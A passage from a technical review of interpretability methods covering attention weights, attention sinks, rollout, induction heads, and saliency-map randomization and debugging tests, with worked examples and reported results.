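For example, suppose three positions have the values 0, 1 and 2. Attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The weights must sum to 1 and the output must stay the same, which leaves 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 free direction. Moving along it raises each outer weight by the same amount and lowers the middle one by twice that amount.

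Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of each row of attention weights that has no effect on the output, and called the remainder effective attention. On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, it matched the raw weights exactly for texts shorter than 64 tokens and correlated less with them as texts grew longer. In BERT's middle layers, the raw weights peak on a separator token that marks the end of a passage, a peak that disappeared in effective attention. However, some effective attention values can be negative, so they can't be read as shares.

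In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) replied that the proof did not account for where the weights come from. A head computes its grid of weights from queries and keys. If each query and key has 64 numbers, the grid of scores before softmax has a rank of at most 64, meaning that at most 64 of its rows are linearly independent. They trained a small transformer on IMDB and, for each review in a sample, built 1,000 alternative grids that followed Brunner and colleagues' conditions. All of these grids required scores of a higher rank than the head could produce.

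This is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that alternative weights should come from a model that could have generated them. But random sampling would easily miss any alternatives that fit the limit, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still considered the weights prone to non-uniqueness. They recommended smaller keys, which restrict the possible grids further. On IMDB, accuracy was higher with keys of two numbers (0.888) than with the usual 64 (0.803).

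Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, restored uniqueness with a different projection, which also keeps each row's sum at 1. With this projection, any two rows that give the same head output have the same projected weights. In the simpler models from the 2019 debate, the projected weights gave almost the same predictions as the originals. Projected weights can be negative, although Naim and Asher claimed they cannot be. For example, for three tokens with values of 0, 1 and 5 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the projection gives about 0.61, 0.47 and −0.08.

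Even a unique set of attention weights describes only one head's output. It doesn't show whether the prediction depends on that head, or which words each position represents by that layer. Developers can also train models to produce misleading attention maps with very little loss of accuracy.

### Large weights on tokens with little content

BERT's peak on the separator token has a simpler explanation, which also applies to texts too short for the proof. A position's contribution to the sum depends on both its weight and the length of its vector. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 adds a vector of length 0.2, although a heatmap would show that position as one-eighth as important.

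Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured this product in BERT on 992 Wikipedia sequences. The separator, full stops and commas had large weights but generally contributed little. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06. Kobayashi and colleagues took this as support for an earlier idea that a head attends to the separator when there is no useful information to collect. Softmax forces the weights to add up to 1, but weight placed on a very short vector has almost no effect.

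The correction also helped with word alignment, where attention weights had done badly. In a German-to-English transformer, the product of weight and vector length gave more accurate alignments than the weights alone. This product still measures only what enters a head's output. Long vectors can cancel each other out, and later layers may not use the result.

In language models that generate text, the largest weights often fall on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that sinks persist even in sequences of random tokens, so they can't depend on meaning. In Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token starts low and rises sharply around layer 2, where the length of that token's hidden vector also rises sharply. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that sink tokens combine these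 very long hidden vectors with unusually small value vectors, and that some models develop further sinks in their middle layers.

*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) offers a reason why the first position is special. In a model that generates text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The first position can attend only to itself, so its output is its own value, unmixed with any other. The paper argues that this contributes to the sink whichever token comes first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) lists several redesigns that reduce sinks, including gates on the attention output. In a model without such changes, a raw attention map may mostly show where the text begins.

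### Tracing attention back to the words

Vector lengths correct the map within a single layer, but they don't undo the mixing from earlier layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) treats the grids as a network of paths from each late position back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer, then represents the residual connection by mixing the result equally with a grid in which every position attends only to itself. Its first method, attention rollout, multiplies these grids from layer to layer. If a position takes 0.6 of its vector from a neighbour, which took 0.5 of its own from the word "key", that path carries 0.3, and rollout adds up all the paths from that position to "key". The other method, attention flow, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe, so a path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows.

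"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets". For 2,000 sentences, it replaced each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how this changed the probability of the correct answer. The table shows rank correlations between these changes and the attention each token received from the position used to predict the answer.

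| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

After the first layer, raw attention loses its connection with the input words, as the mixing would suggest, and rollout and flow both recover much of it. The improvement didn't carry over when Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film-review sentiment. The last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Sentiment is often spread over a sentence, whereas the verb task has one word that obviously carries the answer.

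Both methods use only the attention weights, so they leave out the values and the MLPs. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" to mean what rollout calculates, not how the hidden states develop. Abnar and Zuidema also warned that in text-generating models, both methods would favour early tokens simply because more positions can attend to them.

### Object outlines in vision transformers

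A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. In DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, the last layer's attention maps outlined objects, even though the model was not trained to produce outlines. Other researchers then used these maps to build methods for finding objects without supervision.

The result didn't hold for other models. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found isolated spikes in the attention maps of DINO's successor, DINOv2, and of models trained with labels. DINO was the only model it examined that didn't have them. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) also found none in DINO. The proposed explanation is that large models reuse patches with redundant content to store information about the whole image. If so, a patch of sky may be bright in the attention map because the model stores information there, which has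 little to do with the sky.

The remedy was to add a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The network can use these for storage, and the spikes disappear from the map. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) used attention maps to separate objects from backgrounds. With or without registers, DINOv2 did better than the models DeiT III and CLIP, and registers made its object regions clearer.

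These tests compare a map with the true outline of an object. That is the right check if the goal is to find outlines, but it doesn't show that the model's output depends on the highlighted patches. Registers may make that dependence harder to judge, because a heatmap drawn over the image omits any attention the registers receive.

Clear heatmaps may also fail to help the people who look at them. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, showed a network's classifications of bird photographs to 180 people with no background in the field. Some saw heatmaps, some saw other kinds of explanation and some saw none. They then predicted which images the network would classify correctly. People who had seen heatmaps did not do significantly better than those who had seen no explanation. People did better with explanations based on concepts, such as stripes, or on changes to the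 image that would have altered the network's answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, average usefulness ratings were 1.5 to 2.1 for the heatmaps and 6.1 to 7.4 for the alternatives.

The study's title is broader than its evidence supports. The study used VGG-16, which has no attention layers, and produced its heatmaps with five attribution methods. Akula and Zhu assumed, based on earlier work, that such maps are faithful in image classification. Their results are evidence about how well people can use heatmaps, but not direct evidence about attention weights in transformers.

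### Moving attention and watching the output

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested attention in language models by changing it. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model carry context forward, so they added a constant to the pre-softmax attention score of every such token, in all heads and layers. The largest constant raised average attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%.

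However, performance did not improve significantly in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B, the loss of performance with distance shrank by up to 2.82 percentage points over short distances but grew by up to 1.53 over longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5.03 points, but that result comes from two random seeds. By contrast, inserting new commas at likely clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random words at random places. Dangal and Shakya concluded that these tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain, not because of how much attention they receive.

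The intervention was weaker than the percentages suggest, because the starting values were very small. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, average attention rose from 0.0112 to 0.0139. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise only for tokens five places back, while many of the null results are for tokens 40 to 90 places back. Pushing every head uniformly could also hide opposite effects in different heads. The experiment is evidence against treating average attention as a measure of influence, but it can't rule out that the attention of particular heads matters.

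They also claim, less convincingly, that how quickly attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts. But attention falls more slowly in OPT-1.3B than in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and OPT-1.3B was also better at retrieving a fact from 80 tokens back (84.0% against 58.5%).

*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five interventions on a language model and measured the last layer's attention to each. In a small sample of 36 matched cases, the intervention that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and the only effective one received less. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) presents a method for altering attention. It treats a changed attention pattern as necessary but not sufficient evidence that the output will change, so it also runs controlled comparisons of what the model writes.

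### Induction heads

Some attention patterns correspond to something the model depends on. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how doubts about attention maps led researchers to use ablation, which means disabling heads and measuring the result. Induction heads are the best-known case in which ablation supported the interpretation drawn from the attention pattern.

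Suppose a text mentions "Marta Kowalska" and later has "Marta" again. At the second "Marta", an induction head attends to "Kowalska", the word that followed the first one, and makes it more likely as the next word. Researchers can measure this tendency without choosing examples by eye. As *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) explains, they give the model a sequence of N tokens twice in a row and average the attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first:

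I = (sum of αᵢ,ᵢ₋ₙ₊₁ over the second copy, with n = N) / (N − 1).

The sum leaves out the final token. A score near 1 means that the head nearly always attends to the expected place.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) tested whether models use induction heads for in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. Disabling these heads in small models greatly reduced that ability. In small models with attention layers but no MLPs, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. For small models with MLPs, the paper described the evidence that induction heads were the main mechanism as only suggestive, because attention and MLP layers could produce the effect together.

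An ablation needs a comparison, since disabling any part of a network may do damage. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring 1% and 3% of heads with their averages, and did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers. It also cautioned that a high score is only a proxy for being an induction head, and that confirming that a head is one requires examining its mechanism.

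*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with induction scores of at least 0.869 in all eight small models it examined, compared with about 0.011 expected by chance. Disabling the highest-scoring head significantly reduced copying from context in three of the models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Other heads may also have done the copying in those models. Disabling the MLP in the same layer reduced copying by a similar or greater amount. In Pythia-70m, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head.

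The induction claim is about what a head does across many texts, so it is easier to test than a claim about why a model gave one particular answer. It also explains less than researchers first thought. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes learning from a few examples in the prompt mainly to function-vector heads, a different group whose outputs represent the task that the examples illustrate. Few heads rank near the top on both measures, but function-vector heads tend to have fairly high induction scores. To separate the two, the researchers disabled the top heads of each kind, except those that also ranked in the top 2% for the other.

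## Saliency maps and the randomization tests

Researchers can't disable a saliency map to see what it contributes, as they could with an induction head. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, instead replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that some widely used maps hardly changed.

### The input gradient and its successors

The map that Simonyan and colleagues introduced plots the gradient of a class score S with respect to the image x:

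E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

Such a map often looks speckled because neighbouring pixels can have very different gradients. It can also miss important pixels, a problem researchers call saturation. Suppose a score equals the brightness of one pixel up to a brightness of 1, and stays at 1 for anything brighter. If the pixel's brightness is 2, the gradient is 0, even though turning the pixel black would reduce the score to 0.

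Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value:

E(x) = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x,

where ⊙ means multiplying position by position. If the score is a weighted sum of pixels, this gives exactly what each pixel adds to it. Adebayo and colleagues describe the product as a way to deal with saturation and make maps less diffuse. It doesn't help in the example, though, because 2 × 0 is still 0.

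Integrated gradients do handle that case. The method averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image x̄, usually black, to the real image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images:

E(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + t(x − x̄))/∂x dt.

As the pixel goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, so the pixel gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full amount that would disappear. Over a whole image, the values always add up to S(x) − S(x̄), which is called completeness. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, list completeness among the axioms for a good method, but warn that satisfying axioms doesn't make a map meaningful. Completeness is a single equation over thousands of pixel values, so infinitely many maps satisfy it.

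SmoothGrad deals with the speckle. It adds random noise g to the image N times, computes a map for each noisy copy and takes the average:

E(x) = (1/N) × (E(x + g₁) + … + E(x + g_N)).

Guided backpropagation also produces cleaner pictures, but does so by changing how the gradient travels back through the network. Many image networks use a non-linear step called ReLU, which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. In ordinary backpropagation, the gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input z was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the gradient arriving from the layer above to be positive:

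R_below = R_above × [z > 0] × [R_above > 0],

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. As Wang and colleagues explain, its inventors wanted to improve on deconvnet, the method behind Zeiler and Fergus's drawings, which did badly in networks without max-pooling layers. These layers keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Because guided backpropagation discards negative gradients, it can't show evidence against a class.

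Grad-CAM works from the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters over its input, and each filter k produces a grid of responses, Aₖ. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each grid, uses that average as the grid's weight wₖ, and combines the grids:

E(x) = ReLU(w₁A₁ + … + w_K A_K).

An earlier method, CAM, only worked on networks with a particular pooling layer. Grad-CAM removed that restriction, but its maps are coarse because the last layer's grids are small. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those maps by the guided backpropagation map to restore fine detail.

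### Random weights

Adebayo and colleagues wrote that visual appeal had often guided the development of these methods. They reasoned that a network's weights encode what it has learned, so a map can help people debug the network only if it depends on those weights. They mainly tested Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet dataset. They also used smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing).

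In cascading randomization, they started at the output layer of Inception v3 and replaced the weights with random values block by block, in 17 steps, until no trained weights remained. They recomputed the maps after each step. In a separate experiment, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

They compared the maps with four measures. Two were versions of Spearman's rank correlation, one with the signs of the values and one without, which checks whether two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. The fourth compares the directions of edges. All four measures were very close to zero between saliency maps and random noise.

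The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change on any network or dataset, however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still recognisable after several blocks had been randomized. SSIM, the edge measure and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed well above zero, but the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

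Randomizing single layers gave similar results. The researchers also tried guided backpropagation on a network trained to estimate a child's age in months from a skeletal X-ray. The map looked almost the same when all the network's weights were random. A doctor might have found either map plausible, since both outlined the bones, but the random weights contained no information about age.

### Random labels

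The other randomization test keeps the training procedure but shuffles the labels of the training images, so the labels no longer have any connection to the images. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and on new images it did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared each network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

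They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the map for a model trained on those diagnoses looks the same as the map for a model trained on the correct ones, it can't have explained how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. The guided backpropagation map of a handwritten zero changed visibly but still gave positive importance to most of the digit. Integrated gradients and gradient times input again kept the shape of the digit, but many signs changed. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

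### Why the outline survives

Gradient times input shows how a map can keep its appearance when the gradient has changed completely. Take a row of five pixels, (0, 0, 1, 1, 0), with a bright object in the third and fourth positions. Suppose the trained network's gradient is (0.3, −0.8, 0.5, −0.5, 0.9) and the random network's is (0.6, 0.1, −0.5, 0.5, 0.4). These gradients are almost uncorrelated, but the products are

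(0, 0, 0.5, −0.5, 0) and (0, 0, −0.5, 0.5, 0).

The two maps highlight the same two pixels and differ only in sign, so a heatmap of absolute values would be identical for both networks. In a real image the sizes of the scores would differ too, but a black background would still be zero in both maps. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors, the structure of the image dominated the result, especially in images with large empty areas. The multiplication also gives a black pixel a score of zero even if the network relies on that pixel being black.

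Integrated gradients contain a similar multiplier, x − x̄. For a linear model S(x) = w · x, the gradient is w at every point on the path, so

E(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ w.

Adebayo and colleagues give half this value, but that would violate completeness. If the weights w are random, the plain gradient map is white noise, while the integrated gradients map is a noisy copy of the image.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested the effect of the multiplier by leaving it out. On an Inception network under cascading randomization, the SSIM with the original map was almost half as high without the multiplier, and the maps soon looked random. They then applied integrated gradients to BERT, fine-tuned to classify sentence sentiment. These maps changed under randomization even with the multiplier. A word's vector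 has no visible outline to preserve, and integrated gradients adds up positive and negative values across the vector to get one score per word. The averages, though from only ten examples, suggest that results for images don't carry over to text.

Researchers had already disagreed about the importance of signs. In a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer, Goodfellow and Kim claimed that random and trained networks produce visually and numerically similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent, in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods*. They showed maps from increasingly randomized networks and printed the sum of the scores under each map. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity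 Checks*, summarize the reply as showing that integrated gradients pass the cascading test if the comparison keeps the signs. The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports results with and without the signs.

Keeping the signs changes the assessment of the method more than it helps someone looking at a heatmap. A random network's score also consists of contributions from the bird's pixels, so a map that shows those contributions correctly may still look like a bird. The values can be correct for both the trained and the random network, but a heatmap without signs leaves out the information that would have let the reader tell which network produced it.

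### Edges and reconstructed images

The multiplier can't explain why guided backpropagation failed, since that method has none. Adebayo and colleagues looked for another cause in a very small network. It slides one 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The derivative with respect to a pixel is a sum over the nine filter positions that cover it:

∂S/∂x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₉w₉.

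Here the w's are the filter's weights, and each a is 1 if the ReLU at that position passed its input on and 0 otherwise. In an area of even brightness, the filter gives the same result everywhere, so the nine a's are all 1 or all 0 and every pixel has the same derivative. At an edge, some a's can be 1 and others 0, so the derivative changes, which is why the map can trace edges even though the filter is random.

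In this network, the plain gradient also behaves like an edge detector, although it passed the tests on deeper networks. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that a similar principle might apply to networks with many layers.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps of Inception v3 with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled that output most. A person would also look at the edges of a bird for signs that it is a bird, so a viewer may accept the outline as the reason for the label. Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias.

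Nie, Zhang and Patel had already proved a stronger result for guided backpropagation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018). In a random convolutional network with one hidden layer and enough filters, the map is approximately the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

A patch of two pixels shows why. Let the patch be (1, 0), and suppose four random filters respond to it. The output layer gives a weight of +1 to the filters (0.8, 0.5) and (0.6, −0.5), and a weight of −1 to (0.9, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.3). Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive weights and adds up

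(0.8, 0.5) + (0.6, −0.5) = (1.4, 0),

which is the patch again, only brighter. Every filter that responds to a patch points at least partly in the patch's direction. When the method adds many of them together, their other components cancel and the patch remains. The plain gradient also subtracts the other two filters and gives (0, −0.7), which doesn't resemble the patch. In the random network that Nie and colleagues analysed, it amounts to noise.

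Small filters make the reconstruction easy. In their experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, each of which receives the whole image as input.

A trained network reconstructs only part of the image, because its filters have learned to respond to some patterns and not others. Nie and colleagues used VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network, to compare the maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet images. The guided backpropagation maps were nearly the same for both classes, while the gradient maps differed much more. They also altered a picture of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same, so such a map can't show why the network chose one label over another.

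### Tasks in which a correct map may not change

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, agreed that a useful map must depend on the model but questioned whether these experiments had shown that guided backpropagation maps do not. The correct map for a network trained on MNIST highlights the digit. The map for a random network may highlight it too, because the rest of the image is empty. If the two maps match, the task could be the cause rather than the method. Yona and Greenfeld argued that ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem.

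They described this as confounding, since the task determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researchers test it on. Their remedy is to compare the trained model M_t with the random model M′ over several possible tasks t:

Λ(x) = sum over t of P(t | x) × (E(x; M_t) − E(x; M′)).

Here P(t | x) is the probability that image x came from task t. If all the tasks are ordinary, this reduces to the original test. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks in which they knew what the map should highlight.

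In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images they had altered. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. They also paired ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and labelled each pair using only the photograph from a particular group of classes. In their examples, guided backpropagation maps of the trained networks differed clearly from those of the random ones. The random network's map of the espresso and baboon covered both photographs, while the trained network's map covered only the espresso.

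These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model, but they are compatible with Nie and colleagues' account. Training on the espresso task can produce filters that no longer respond to baboons, and the partial reconstruction will then leave out the baboon. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, and did not test whether the map for a single network changes with the class being explained. They concluded that the randomization test may be too weak to choose between methods, because both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed their version.

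*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) found that the choice of network mattered too. The study used three networks that locate and label objects in photographs, and rated how strongly the maps changed under randomization. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with both guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. Faster R-CNN scored 1 with guided backpropagation and 5 with integrated gradients. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and gives the same map as the plain gradient. The ratings were subjective and covered 15 detections, but the match with the plain gradient follows from the definition of guided backpropagation.

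### Disagreement with occlusion

Binder and colleagues began with a conflict between the randomization test and occlusion tests like Zeiler and Fergus's, which covered parts of a photograph. For 1,000 ImageNet images on three networks, they replaced the 30 regions rated highest in each map, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy of the image and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation clearly did better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. Both methods had scored badly under randomization.

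Part of the explanation lies in the similarity measure. Leaving out small constants, the part of SSIM that compares the patterns of maps A and B is

2σ_AB / (σ_A² + σ_B²),

where σ_AB is their covariance and σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.6, the result is 0.6. If one map is unrelated noise, the covariance is 0 and so is the result. In the randomization test a low similarity counts as success, so a method that draws random dots would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks often resemble noise, which gives noisy methods an advantage over smoother ones whether or not they are more faithful.

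SSIM can also overstate the similarity between maps. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that randomizing Faster R-CNN produced checkerboard patterns in its maps, which raised the similarity score even when the patterns had moved across the image.

Binder and colleagues' other explanation concerns cascading randomization, which starts at the output and works down, so some lower layers keep their trained weights until the last step. Before that step, the network computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the random layers above them. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, neither does the whole network, whatever g is, so a faithful map must give that pixel zero both before and after randomization. On a trained VGG-16 whose upper layers had been randomized, LRP maps still gave little importance to grass and the surface of a lake.

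Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to stay influential, so many bright areas stay bright. Suppose a random layer combines equal numbers of large and small inputs, with the large ones ten times the size of the small ones. If the large inputs make a positive contribution, the small ones have only about a 3% chance of matching it.

Some networks also have skip connections, which copy values past a layer and add them back in later. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the output of such a network, ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still correlated because most of the signal had gone around the random layer. The LRP map barely changed, as it should if the network has barely changed.

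This is a good reason not to penalise a method for every map that survives partial randomization. It doesn't apply when all the weights are random, because no trained lower layers remain. Nie and colleagues' proof explains why guided backpropagation still produced almost the same X-ray map in that case.

The occlusion results aren't a full defense of guided backpropagation either. If a photograph shows one object, the object's outline probably covers many of the pixels that matter, so a map could do well in an occlusion test without showing anything specific to the class. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion has the same weaknesses as other removal tests. They accept that randomizing the weights should change an explanation, but argue that the similarity score should be used only as a yes-or-no test, not to rank the methods that pass.

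### Revised tests and newer maps

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two changes to the weight-randomization test. One version samples repeatedly to reduce the effect of noise. The other replaces the similarity measure with a test of complexity. It randomizes the whole network at once and checks whether the map becomes more complex, on the assumption that a map loses its structure when the network has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), an earlier workshop version, reports that both changes made the results more reliable.

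The complexity version addresses several of Binder and colleagues' objections. Because all the weights are random, no trained layers remain to preserve parts of the original map. A method that draws random dots should no longer get an excellent score, because its maps are already noise and randomization can't make them much more complex. The test still relies on the assumption that a faithful map of a random network should look disordered. This may not hold for a map that includes the image as a multiplier, or for a convolutional network that responds to edges before any training.

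The original procedure has become a standard check for new methods. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) applied cascading randomization to its own method, WAM, on 1,000 ImageNet images. The correlation with the original maps fell significantly as more layers were randomized. This supports the claim that WAM depends on the model's weights, but not the claim that it identifies the right parts of the image.

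In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) designed a vision transformer to produce a map of how much each image patch contributes to the class score. The model stops patches from exchanging information with one another, so the score is an exact sum of their individual contributions. They tested the maps by adding or removing patches in order of importance and tracking the probability of the predicted class. They report better results than other interpretable transformers, with some loss of accuracy.

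Here the designers built the network to produce the map, so the map is no longer a by-product. But each patch's contribution still includes an attention weight, and softmax makes that weight depend on the other patches. Removing a patch can therefore change the score by more or less than the contribution shown for it.

### What a pass and a fail establish

Failing the test shows that, for a particular network and set of images, the map doesn't depend on what the network learned. An auditor can't use such a map to discover a bias or a bug that came from training. The highlighted pixels may still be important, since an outline of the only object in a photograph may cover important pixels by chance. The method may also pass on another task, as guided backpropagation did with the espresso and the baboon. Before counting an unchanged map as a failure, the tester should check that randomization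 changed the network's output. If the output is nearly the same, a faithful map may be nearly the same too.

Passing a randomization test shows only that a map depends at least partly on the weights or labels. Suppose someone flips the plain gradient map from left to right. Randomizing the network changes the flipped map exactly as much as the original, so both get the same rank correlation and both pass. But if a photograph shows a bird on the left, the flipped map highlights the empty sky on the right. Covering the highlighted pixels would reveal the mistake, because the score for "bird" would hardly change.

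## Whether saliency maps help people find a model's faults

A saliency map can depend on a network's weights and still not help people find the network's faults. To measure how useful maps are for this, researchers need a model with a known fault, so they usually plant one themselves.

### Models with planted bugs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When they tested it on backgrounds with no animals, it labelled skies as birds and bamboo forests as dogs 97% of the time. The network had clearly learned to use the background, so a faithful saliency map should highlight the background.

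They compared 15 kinds of map with two masks, using SSIM, the similarity index from the randomization tests. Most of the maps picked out the background. Against the stricter mask, which put all the importance on the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against the looser mask, but this is weaker evidence because they had weighted that mask by each method's own map of the bare background.

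The maps were less useful for other bugs. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images and compared the maps for those images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity between the two sets was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps would hardly help anyone find the mislabelled images.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each model. With gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients maps, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most testers noticed that the second model's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Testers rejected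 the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The researchers caution that people may rely more on maps in tasks where they can't check the predictions themselves.

### Cues that the user does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether saliency maps reveal a cue that nobody has mentioned. They used X-rays of hands and knees as well as photographs of dogs. They added a small hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. These cues are spurious because they predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with it.

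To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images the model had put in other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They classed a model as reliant if more than 85% of predictions switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue. The table shows how closely maps of tagged images matched a mask covering only the tag. The hand X-rays were used to estimate bone age.

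| Method | Bone age, reliant model | Bone age, normal model | Dog breeds, reliant model | Dog breeds, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps usually highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the model ignored it. For dog breeds, the normal model's gradient maps matched the tag slightly better than the reliant model's. A highlighted tag therefore did not show that the model was using it. None of the methods reliably showed that a model relied on the blur.

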